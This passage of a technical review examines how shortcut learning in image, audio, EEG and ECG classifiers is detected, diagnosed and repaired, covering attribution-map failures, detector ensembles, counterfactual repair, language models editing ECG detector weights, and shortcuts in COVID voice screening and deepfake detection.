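The maps often marked the tag even when the network did not use it. For dog breeds, one method's maps were closer to the ideal for the network that did not use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). An auditor who saw only the first network's maps could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it relied on the tag.

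The maps also missed shortcuts. All four methods had trouble revealing the blurred background, even though the researchers knew to look for it. And a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, so an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag would have to notice something odd in the maps of ordinary images.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether that was likely by comparing the two networks' maps of tag-free images. For three methods the maps were only weakly similar (0.32–0.42). This difference is of little use as a warning, because an auditor seldom has a copy of the network without the shortcut to compare, and two networks trained separately may produce different maps anyway.

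A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, is better evidence of what an auditor would notice. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

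| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations lowered people's confidence a little, but healthy classifiers also got median ratings of 3 or 4, so a rating of 3 is weak evidence that people rejected a classifier. Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rated the faulty classifier below the middle of the scale. Concept scores measure how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, such as pictures of the tag, so they can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

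### Why a map highlights a watermark

In a well-known success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often in one class than the other. Many people took this as proof that the maps can reveal what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not learned to use it.

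One study trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the label. In the third version, it never appeared. Networks trained on the confounded version used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones.

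The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. They measured

relative importance = average importance in the watermark's area / average importance over the whole image.

The watermark's relative importance was about 1 for test images without the watermark and about 2 for those with it, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. Depending on the method, whether the test image had the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in relative importance. Between the confounded and balanced networks, the training version explained only 2–3%. Relative importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

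An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps. Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, left the pictures unchanged but altered the maps. After this change, two of the five methods assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect bright or sharply outlined parts of the image.

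That conclusion may be slightly too strong. A watermark can affect a network's output without being a learned shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on balanced test images (an AUC of 0.87, against 0.90 without watermarks), so it was partly right for the watermark to be highlighted in their maps. The researchers also discarded the sign of each score, which could have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog" in the confounded networks only. But auditors often look at maps without signs, which show only patches of high and low importance, and they can't tell from such a map whether the network learned a shortcut. They would have to edit the highlighted feature and watch the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the text markers on chest X-rays.

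### Looking for predictions that rely on the wrong input

Some classifiers take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and a doctor's report. If such a model normally relies on the report but bases one diagnosis almost entirely on the image, that diagnosis may be worth checking. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea, called counterfactual modality attribution.

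Their method first uses generative models to find an edited image *I*′ and an edited text *T*′ that together change the prediction. It then tries all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Let *v* be the log-odds of the original prediction, which is above zero when the model considers that prediction more likely than not. The contributions are

image = *v*(*I*, *T*′) − *v*(*I*′, *T*′),

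text = *v*(*I*′, *T*) − *v*(*I*′, *T*′),

interaction = *v*(*I*, *T*) − *v*(*I*, *T*′) − *v*(*I*′, *T*) + *v*(*I*′, *T*′).

Suppose *v* is 3 for the original pair, 2.5 with only the text edited, −1.5 with only the image edited, and −2 with both edited. The image then contributes 4.5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0, so the image accounts for 90% of the total. The method compares these three numbers with those of 100 or 200 reference inputs. At the main threshold, it flags an input whose numbers are more unusual than those of about nine-tenths of the reference inputs.

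Hasić and colleagues tested a detection method on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In a set of handwritten digits paired with text records, 2% of the images had a small corner mark that indicated a zero, and 2% of the texts had a line that revealed the digit. In a set of chest X-rays with reports, 6% of the images had a hospital marker that indicated "abnormal". The method flagged every image shortcut in the evaluation and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

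These rates come from a small, selected set of cases. The researchers started with 15 inputs of each kind for the digits and 10 of each kind for the X-rays. Of the inputs with a shortcut, they kept only those where the classifier was shown to follow the shortcut even though the rest of the input pointed to another label. The published percentages are consistent with 12 digits with the corner mark, 14 with the revealing text and 10 X-rays with the marker, each tested three times. The method raised no false alarms on 10 ordinary X-rays, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%. At a looser threshold, the method caught 81% of the text shortcuts but also flagged 4–7% of the ordinary inputs.

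The selection is suitable for testing whether the method detects reliance on a shortcut when it occurs. It does not show how well the method would work on everyday inputs, where the shortcut and the real evidence usually agree. The planted shortcuts also had to be rare, because the method looks for unusual predictions. If every X-ray shows which hospital it came from, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, then relying on the hospital is normal for the model, and the method has no unusual prediction to find. The X-ray classifier also normally drew about 72% of its attribution from the text, so a switch to the image was easy to notice.

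Detection worked about as well without the generated edits. InterSHAP, an older method, also separates the contributions of image, text and their interaction, but produces no edit to inspect. Its AUC for telling shortcut cases from ordinary ones was 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays, compared with 0.987 and 1.000 for the new method. The edits did help locate the shortcut. Their overlap with the planted image marks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays. No other method exceeded 0.56 on the digits or 0.15 on the X-rays.

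### Detectors that disagree about the same X-rays

If single methods are unreliable, an auditor might run many of them and count how many detect a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods in one software package and compares 13 that need only a network's learned representations. These 13 methods look for signs that the representations contain information about a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex or race, beyond what the diagnosis explains.

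The researchers first made artificial representations, some with a planted difference between groups and some without. They then ran the detectors on representations that seven networks produced from real chest X-rays, and on photographs from CelebA, where traits such as blond hair are known to correlate with gender. The table shows the results for five detectors.

| Detector | False alarms on artificial data | Sex in X-rays | Race in X-rays | Gender-linked traits in CelebA |
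|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (a classifier trained to predict the attribute) | 0% | 6 of 7 networks | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Clustering | 0% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Statistical test | 40% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Geometric test | 0%, or 100% for longer representations | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Demographic parity (compares predictions between groups) | 100% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

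Three of the 13 detectors, including demographic parity, flagged the artificial data every time, even when it contained no shortcut, so their results on real data mean very little. The geometric test always gave a false alarm on artificial representations with 256 or more dimensions, yet it never flagged the X-rays, so error rates measured on artificial data evidently don't carry over to real representations.

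Cajas and colleagues recommend looking for agreement among detectors. On the artificial data, requiring seven yes votes out of 12 produced no false alarms and still detected moderate group differences. However, three of the 12 detectors always voted yes and four never did, so the rule in effect required yes votes from four of the other five.

Agreement is weaker on the real X-rays. For race in a second hospital collection, each of the four networks got yes votes from five of the 13 detectors. In three of the networks, three of those votes came from the detectors that always vote yes. A fourth came from a frequency-based detector that always raised a false alarm on artificial representations of 512 numbers, the longest tested. The case for race in those three networks therefore rests mainly on clustering, which missed all three known correlations in CelebA.

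The probes probably missed information about race in the representations. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. They suggest that the representations encode sex in a simple form that a probe can read, and race in a more scattered form that it can't. This is plausible, but the clinical data contain no planted answer to check it against. An auditor who used only probes could have wrongly concluded that the representations contained no information about race.

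None of the detectors can show that a diagnosis depends on sex or race, because a representation can contain information that the final decision ignores, as with the scanner fingerprints in photoacoustic images. The researchers describe their results as a sign of possible risk that needs further investigation.

### Similar loss, different counterfactual distance

Counterfactual tests measure an effect on a model's decision, but their results also depend on how easily the model's predictions change in general. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured how much this varies between models that perform about equally well. They kept the weights of pretrained networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on each network's representations. They then moved each representation in small steps towards the runner-up class until the prediction changed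 or the search reached the step limit or a fixed maximum distance.

For each dataset, the study compared the two models with the closest validation losses. On chest X-rays, the losses differed by 0.02, but the share of predictions that the search could change differed by 27 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the losses differed by 0.06 and the share by 65 points. On film reviews, the losses differed by only 0.01, but the average distance moved differed by 0.49, the largest such gap in the study.

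Different networks may represent the same images on different scales, which could account for some of these gaps. Gemou and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by retraining only the linear classifier from new random starting weights. For film reviews represented by the language model BERT, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places while the success rate varied by 33 points. The search may contribute to this variation. Each step is proportional to the linear classifier's weights, so when the weights are small, the search moves the representation slowly and may run out of steps.

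Although the experiments contained no planted shortcut and edited representations rather than images, they still matter for comparing models. If adding a hospital tag changes 20% of one model's predictions and 5% of another's, the first model may rely more on the tag, or its predictions may lie closer to the decision boundary. A sham edit on both models would help distinguish these explanations.

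### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Another way to check a diagnosis is to act on it. If a classifier really relies on a shortcut, training it to ignore that shortcut should improve its accuracy on the cases where the shortcut misleads it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

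1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual explanation that changes the classifier's answer.
2. Show both images to a "teacher", who judges whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the classifier was wrong to change its answer. Add the edited image to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat.

Suppose a classifier of hair colour changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the generator makes a woman look like a man without changing the hair. The teacher labels the edited picture "blond", and it becomes a new training example of a blond man. Nobody has to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on gender, or label the training pictures by gender.

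The researchers tested the method on five datasets. In one, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a square, which correlated with the brightness of the background. In another, it had to recognise smiles in pictures with a copyright tag that was more visible in one class. The most practical dataset came from toxicity tests on rats, which require someone to count two types of ovarian follicle. Biologists distinguish the types by their layers of cells, but the growing type is also usually larger, so a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly.

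The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50%. "Random variants" means adding generated versions of the training images without a teacher. The next column gives the best result from four other repair methods.

| Task | Before repair | Random variants | Best other method | Counterfactual distillation |
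|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, with copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, with gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells, with hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type, with size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation did best on four of the five tasks, even though the other repair methods received perfect labels for the shortcut, which auditors rarely have. But in most experiments the teacher was a second network trained on more data without the planted correlation, and anyone with such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation, and the human's feedback also improved the classifier.

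When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the gains come from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. But wrong labels would hurt the classifier wherever the gains came from, so the random variants are a better control. They made no difference on three of the tasks and helped much less than distillation on the other two.

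A successful repair doesn't prove that the suspected shortcut was the problem. Distillation also improved classifiers when the researchers had planted no correlation. They attribute this to other, unknown shortcuts, although the teacher's additional training data could explain it too. Counterfactuals made after the repair give more specific evidence. Before the repair, the counterfactual edits that changed a follicle's label altered its size, and afterwards they altered the cells inside it. This suggests that the classifier had switched to the core feature, at least in the published examples.

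A failed repair is ambiguous too, because the generator may have caused the failure. When the researchers replaced their generator with FastDiME, accuracy on the squares still reached 88.1%, but accuracy on the cancer images fell from 55.3% before the repair to 50.8% after it. A third generator, ACE, worked almost as well as the original on smiles but made no difference on squares or cancer images.

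Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared counterfactual distillation with four other methods under harder conditions, with little data and a shortcut almost as common in the validation set as in the training set. Counterfactual distillation was again the most consistent. Both researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

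The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically by grouping similar attribution maps, hoping that each group would correspond to a different way of reaching a decision. This worked poorly when the features were complex or when few images broke the link between shortcut and label, which are the conditions in which an auditor would most need a reliable method. Having few such images also made it hard to choose settings or to tell which repaired model was best.

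### Diagnosis by language models

Large language models can now look for the cause of a failure themselves. Varam and colleagues gave three of them the heart-attack detectors described earlier, in which mains hum, a calibration pulse or a filter setting had become a shortcut. The language models were Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Each language model could read and change all of the detector's more than 940,000 weights, but it was not allowed to train the network. It had recordings from a second "hospital" where the artefact no longer predicted the label, with diagnoses for 500 of them. It could run the detector up to 30 times, including on signals it had written itself, so it could carry out counterfactual probes. The model was not told what the artefact was, but it was told that the detector did worse at the second hospital, especially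 on heart attacks, and that a detector should not rely on anything that does not come from the heart.

Opus and GLM identified all three artefacts, while DeepSeek identified the hum and the pulse but not the filter. Opus described the filter as leaving frequencies up to 21 Hz intact and removing everything above 29 Hz, close to the true values of 20 and 30 Hz.

The language models then edited the weights to switch the shortcut off. The table gives the percentage of heart-attack calls that the artefact could flip before and after each edit.

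| Artefact | Before | Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Filter setting | 75% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

Opus and GLM removed nearly all of the detectors' reliance on the shortcut in every case, and DeepSeek removed most of it. The detectors' AUC on new recordings rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86, except after DeepSeek's edit against the filter, when it reached 0.79.

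DeepSeek's partial success with the filter shows that a repair can work without a correct diagnosis. The same study's experiments with EEG networks show this more clearly. Varam and colleagues damaged the weights of healthy networks directly, for instance by exchanging the two outputs or by swapping the left and right electrodes. When Opus could check its edits against accuracy on practice data, it restored the performance lost to these two faults by finding changes that happened to cancel the damage. But no language model correctly explained either fault in more than 17% of its runs.

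To check for false alarms, the researchers included an ECG detector without any shortcut, which did worse at the second hospital only because the patients there were more seriously ill. None of the language models invented an artefact, but only Opus gave a fully correct explanation. Each model had only one attempt at this single case and at each of the three artefacts, so the error rates are very uncertain. Mains hum and calibration pulses are familiar features of ECGs, so a language model may find them easier to recognise than an artefact that nobody has described.

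For each artefact, the best edit scored 0.007–0.029 lower in AUC than the best conventional repair, which used the same 500 diagnoses. Some conventional repairs, such as retraining the detector on recordings with the artefact added at random, required knowing the cause. An engineer could therefore use the language model to find the artefact and ordinary training to remove its influence.

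## Raw signals compared with hand-engineered features

Developers can also prevent a model from using an artefact by choosing the model's inputs. For example, a model that receives only a patient's heart rate can't use mains hum in an ECG, because the hum doesn't change the rate.

Let *φ*(*x*) be the features that a program computes from a raw input *x*. A classifier that receives only *φ*(*x*) must give the same output for any two inputs with the same features, so an artefact can affect the output only if it changes *φ*(*x*). For example, if the features include the power between 45 and 55 Hz, European mains hum changes them because it is at 50 Hz. An artefact can change even a measured heart rate if the software mistakes a calibration pulse for a heartbeat.

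This protection can also discard useful information. A model given only heart rate receives identical inputs for two patients whose hearts beat 70 times a minute, even if the shape of one patient's heartbeat shows a heart attack. Training can't restore that difference, but a network trained on the raw voltages could learn it.

Features designed for one task may discard what another task needs. Teng, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *ARawNet*, give the example of the mel scale, which engineers use to divide sound into frequency bands. It follows human hearing, which is less sensitive to detail at high frequencies. The mel value of a frequency *f* in hertz is

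*m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700),

so a band that covers a fixed number of mels is between eight and nine times as wide at 7,000 Hz as at 200 Hz. This suits speech recognition, but a speech synthesiser may leave traces in the fine detail of the high frequencies. Mel features also discard phase, which is the timing of the wave at each frequency.

### The background of a brain or heart recording

A power spectrum shows how much power a recording has at each frequency. In an EEG, rhythms such as the alpha rhythm at about 10 Hz appear as peaks on a broad background that falls steadily as frequency rises. Researchers usually explain what an EEG model has learned in terms of these rhythms, but the model could instead be using the background, which also varies with age, alertness, disease and recording conditions.

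Hand-engineered features don't necessarily separate a rhythm from the background. The power between 8 and 12 Hz, a common measure of the alpha rhythm, rises whenever the background rises, even in a person with no alpha rhythm.

Bindra and Panwar measured how much models depend on the background in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance*. They described each EEG spectrum as

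log₁₀ *S*(*f*) = *b* − *χ* log₁₀ *f* + peaks,

where *S*(*f*) is the power at frequency *f*, *b* sets the height of the background and *χ* its steepness. If *χ* is 2, the background has 100 times less power at 10 Hz than at 1 Hz, so its waves are 10 times smaller.

To flatten the background of a raw recording, the researchers split the signal into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase. They divided each amplitude by the fitted background's amplitude at the same frequency, kept the phases unchanged, and added the waves back together. They then rescaled the result to the recording's original strength. In the example, this makes the waves at 10 Hz ten times larger relative to those at 1 Hz. A rhythm with four times the power of the background around it keeps that ratio.

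Researchers trained models on ordinary recordings and tested them on flattened ones. One task was to tell normal from abnormal EEGs in a Temple University Hospital collection, with 253 people in the test set. The other was to tell normal from abnormal ECGs, using 21,375 ten-second recordings from the public PTB-XL collection. For both tasks, they compared a linear model that received only the power spectrum with networks that received the raw signal. They also tested pretrained EEG networks after training them further on the EEG task.

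A model that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so the last column of the table shows what share of its advantage over guessing each model lost.

| Task and model | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, flattened | Loss | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, linear model on spectrum | 0.752 | 0.592 | 0.160 | 63% |
| EEG, three raw-signal networks | 0.796–0.816 | 0.687–0.727 | 0.070–0.129 | 24–41% |
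| EEG, six pretrained networks | 0.770–0.802 | 0.677–0.727 | 0.057–0.110 | 20–36% |
| ECG, linear model on spectrum | 0.707 | 0.607 | 0.100 | 48% |
| ECG, three raw-signal networks | 0.860–0.866 | 0.508–0.538 | 0.322–0.358 | 89–98% |

On EEGs, the linear model depended on the background more than any of the networks. This is unsurprising, because the background makes up much of a power spectrum and the model had little other input. On ECGs, the linear model depended on it least, and the raw-signal networks' performance fell almost to chance. Choosing features by hand therefore did not consistently reduce reliance on the background.

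The comparison is inexact because flattening removed both the height and the slope of the background for the linear model, while the edit to raw signals restored the recording's overall strength at the end. Part of the linear model's loss may come from missing information about signal strength.

Pretraining made little difference to the losses on EEGs. The opposite edit, which kept the background and the phases but removed the peaks, reduced balanced accuracy to 0.57–0.58 for the three ordinary networks and 0.64–0.70 for the six pretrained ones. The ordinary networks lost more accuracy without the peaks than without the background, so the background was only part of what they used.

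A seventh pretrained network, BENDR, failed its sham control, in which the researchers ran the editing procedure but put the original amplitudes back. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500. The researchers suggest that BENDR is unusually sensitive to tiny changes in the waveform. But the sham should return almost exactly the same signal, so an error in how the procedure handled BENDR's inputs could also explain the drop.

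For the same reason, passing the sham control is weak evidence for the other models. The control only tests whether converting a signal to frequencies and back damages it, so a network could still fail on a flattened recording simply because the recording is so unlike its training data. A stricter sham would change the spectrum by a similar amount without removing the background.

Unfamiliarity is a particular concern for ECGs. A straight-line background fits their spectra poorly (a median *R*² of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit), because a regular heartbeat produces many evenly spaced peaks. Flattening also changes the shape of each heartbeat by shrinking slow waves relative to fast ones. Cardiologists diagnose disease from that shape, and a network trained on voltages can use it too. The linear model doesn't receive the shape, so the edit can't disrupt that model in the same way. The networks'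 performance may therefore have dropped so much because the edit damaged their core features. Bindra and Panwar call the ECG analysis a proof of principle.

### Artefact or sign of disease

A model that relies on the background isn't necessarily using a shortcut. In both collections, the people with abnormal recordings were older. In PTB-XL, their average age was 65, compared with 52 for the others. The background changes with age, so a model could use it to recognise older people. Such a model would do well wherever sick patients tend to be older, but a doctor would learn nothing from it that isn't already in the patient's notes.

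To test this explanation, Bindra and Panwar paired each abnormal recording with a normal one from a person of the same sex and within five years of age. On ECGs, the linear model's loss from flattening fell from 0.100 to 0.032, so most of what it had gained from the background seems to have come from age and sex. The networks still lost 0.299–0.312, so they were using something beyond age and sex, though it could have been the shape of the heartbeat.

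On EEGs, the linear model lost almost as much as before (0.148 instead of 0.160). Two of the networks also lost about as much as before (0.087 and 0.082), while the third lost 0.213 instead of 0.129. The matched test set had only 174 people, so that increase may be chance. Because none of the losses fell much, the background seems to contain information about abnormal EEGs that age and sex do not explain.

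This information could still come from the way the recordings were made. Equipment and procedures may change over time, so the researchers split the EEGs by date. The linear model lost 0.118 within the early recordings and 0.204 within the late ones. It lost 0.146 or 0.164 when they trained it on one period and tested it on the other, so these changes can't be the whole explanation. Medication and drowsiness remain possible causes, because both can affect the background and may differ between the groups.

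Bindra and Panwar conclude that the background in clinical EEGs may be both a confounder and a real sign of disease, and that one may need to separate the two instead of removing the background. That seems right, but their edit can't separate them because it removes the entire background.

The answer is clearer for sleep. The researchers trained models to tell waking from sleeping in 30-second pieces of EEG from 78 people. Flattening lowered the balanced accuracy of a network called EEGNet from 0.939 to 0.502, while the network reached 0.879 with the background alone, without the peaks. Earlier work had linked the slope of the background to how alert a person is, so relying on the background here is not a shortcut, because it is a direct sign of what the model should detect. It would still be wrong to say that the network had learned to recognise sleep rhythms.

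By contrast, flattening had almost no effect on any of the four models tested on distinguishing N2 from N3, two depths of sleep, even though the recordings came from the same people. The researchers suggest that these models used the shape of slow brain waves.

Flattening also had little effect in a task where 109 people imagined moving their left or right fist and networks had to identify which fist it was. Two networks' scores fell by 0.005 and 0.014, and a third's rose by 0.010. The background in this task evidently contains little information about the label, or the networks did not need it.

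These two results suggest more strongly than the sham control does that flattening doesn't simply ruin an EEG. It could still do so for other tasks, because each network was trained separately and may be more or less sensitive to unfamiliar signals. The audit has no unaffected task for ECGs, where one would have been most useful.

### COVID-19 in the sound of a voice

A model can also detect a real effect of a disease and still be of little use. During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and voices, often with excellent results. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Most had taken a test because they had symptoms. As a result, the correlation between symptoms and infection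 was 0.66 in the data, compared with about 0.15 in an illustrative general population.

The researchers compared a linear classifier with two pretrained deep networks. The classifier, which served as the baseline, used 6,373 hand-engineered features, such as shimmer, a measure of how unsteady a voice is. The networks were a transformer and a convolutional network that also estimates its own uncertainty. Both received mel spectrograms, which show the strength of each mel-scale frequency band over time. The study therefore compares fixed summaries of a sound with features learned from a partly engineered input, and it did not test raw waveforms.

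The table gives each model's AUC on recordings of a spoken sentence. In the matched test, 907 infected and 907 uninfected people had the same mix of ages, genders and symptoms. The "new groups" test included regions, ethnicities and first languages absent from training, but did not match infected and uninfected people for symptoms. The last two columns come from the same trained models.

| Model | Random test | New groups | Matched test |
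|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered features, linear | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.596 |
| Convolutional network | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.623 |
| Transformer | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |

The deep networks did slightly better throughout, but all three models lost about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing from the random test to the matched test. The engineered features did not reduce this loss, because they describe how a voice sounds, which a sore throat or a blocked nose can change.

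A rule that ignores the recording and predicts infection whenever a person has symptoms would have an AUC of 0.85 in this study, about the same as the best audio model. In the matched test, the same rule would score 0.50. This makes it likely that the audio models mostly detected symptoms.

COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so symptoms are not an artefact in the way a hospital's marker is. But people can report their symptoms without an audio model. In a simulated general population, a model using questionnaire answers about symptoms, age and similar facts had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model and 0.787 for the two combined.

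Even the remaining AUC of about 0.60 may come partly from differences between infected and uninfected people other than COVID-19 itself, such as their recording environments. Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's engineered features with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound specific to the disease. The linear model's AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, though the researchers do not consider this result conclusive.

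### Music genres below the range of hearing

Engineered features can also pass on an unintended artefact. GTZAN is a collection of 1,000 thirty-second music clips in ten genres. In *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013), Andén and Mallat classified these clips with up to 91.4% accuracy, using features computed by the scattering transform. The transform passes the sound through a set of frequency filters and measures how the strength of each output changes over time. A second layer then filters those changes.

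Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, investigated why these systems did so well. Because the features have exact definitions, the researchers could work out which frequencies each one measures. Of the 85 features in the first layer, 12 came from filters centred below 20 Hz, which people can't hear. A decision tree using only those 12 features classified 60.4% of the clips correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

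They then removed sound below 20 Hz from the test clips and checked that they could not hear the difference. They did this for a random split of the clips into training and test sets, and for a cleaned split that left out 70 duplicated or distorted clips and put no artist in both sets. The table gives the accuracy of the original type of classifier, which is more powerful than a decision tree.

| Features | Random division, original | Random division, filtered | Cleaned division, original | Cleaned division, filtered |
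|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel bands | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

An inaudible change lowered every system's accuracy, so all of them were sensitive to sound that people don't use to recognise a genre. It is less certain how much this sound helped them. In the cleaned division, the 12 inaudible features alone gave an accuracy of only 22.5%, yet filtering lowered the one-layer system's accuracy by more than 32 points. The features are logarithms, so removing nearly all the sound in a band gives them extreme values, and these unfamiliar values probably caused some of the drop. Filtering out an equally narrow but unimportant band would have helped to measure this effect.

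The decision tree's drop from 60.4% to 22.5% is more informative because it involved no filtering. Very low frequencies may identify a particular artist, album or recording set-up, which predicts the genre only when similar recordings appear in the training data.

Engineered features made this problem much easier to find and correct, though they did not prevent it. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues could identify the suspicious features from their definitions before running any test, and they suggest changing the filters so that the transform excludes frequencies below 20 Hz. An auditor of an end-to-end network would first have to guess that inaudible sound mattered.

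### Fake voices from unfamiliar systems

Fake-voice detection allows the most direct comparison, because researchers have trained many raw-audio and engineered-feature detectors on the same data. Most detectors with engineered features now feed a spectrogram into a deep network. People choose the spectrogram's frequency bands, and training determines which patterns in them the network uses.

The 2019 ASVspoof test set contains fake speech from 13 systems, 11 of which do not appear in the training data. Published results differ on whether raw audio or engineered features work better on this set. Teng and colleagues cite an equal error rate (EER) of 5.1% for the raw-waveform detector RawNet2 and 2.5% for a network that used the constant-Q transform, whose frequency bands are spaced like musical notes. The EER of the same network with an ordinary spectrogram was 8.8%, so the choice of engineered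 feature mattered more than the choice between engineered features and raw audio.

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve detectors, trained them all the same way, and found the opposite order. The best raw-waveform detector had an EER of 1.2%, and the best spectrogram detector had 6.2%. They did not tune each detector separately, which may have favoured some designs.

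The two kinds of input may complement each other. Teng and colleagues added a small raw-waveform network to a detector based on the constant-Q transform and lowered its EER from 1.7% to 1.1%. The combination did better on 10 of the 13 systems. On the voice-conversion system A18, the EER fell from 5.3% to 0.9%, but on another, A17, it rose from 2.4% to 3.1%. The rise is surprising because *Auxiliary Rawnet*, an earlier version of the work, notes that RawNet2 detects A17 well, so a raw-waveform network's strengths evidently don't always carry over to a smaller one.

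These error rates don't show that any detector relies on core features, because a detector can also lower its error on this test set by using the length of the opening silence. A spectrogram preserves that length as well as a waveform does, so a detector can learn the shortcut from either input.

In *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*, Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022) made attribution maps for two similar networks, one taking raw waveforms as input and the other spectrograms. For fakes from one text-to-speech system, the waveform network's maps mostly marked vowels. The spectrogram network's maps often marked the first half-second, perhaps because that system's fakes begin with a shorter silence. The maps suggest that the networks used different cues, and that the engineered input rather than the raw one led to the shortcut. But maps can mark features that a network does not use, and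 the researchers did not edit the silence to check.

Müller and colleagues ran a harder test with recordings from outside the ASVspoof collection. Their In-the-Wild set contains 37.9 hours of real and fake speech by 58 politicians and celebrities, gathered from the internet. The best raw-waveform detector, RawNet2, had an equal error rate (EER) of 33.9%, and the best spectrogram detector had one of 37.4%. Most raw-waveform detectors had EERs between 34% and 46%. Only 6 of the 48 combinations of network, spectrogram and clip length had an EER below 50%, and one reached 91%.

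An EER far above 50% means that some of the cues a detector associates with real speech are more common in fakes in the new data, or the reverse. One possible reason is that the genuine voices in ASVspoof were recorded in a studio. If a detector treats clean sound as a sign of real speech, it may reject a politician's speech in a noisy hall and accept a clean fake. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they found that adding the ASVspoof test set to RawNet2's training data barely helped, with an EER of 33.1%.

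Other work confirms that engineered features do badly on this set. In *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), every detector with hand-engineered features had an EER above 50%, while one with a pretrained speech network reached 27.5%. *Improved DeepFake Detection Using Whisper Features* (2023) reports that the two detectors with the worst results on In-the-Wild had EERs of only 1.5% and 2.2% on ASVspoof data. Both used compact spectral summaries that are standard in speech research. The paper suggests that these features suit the fakes in ASVspoof but capture traces that are uncommon in fakes from the internet. People can therefore overfit to a benchmark when they choose features, much as a network can during training.

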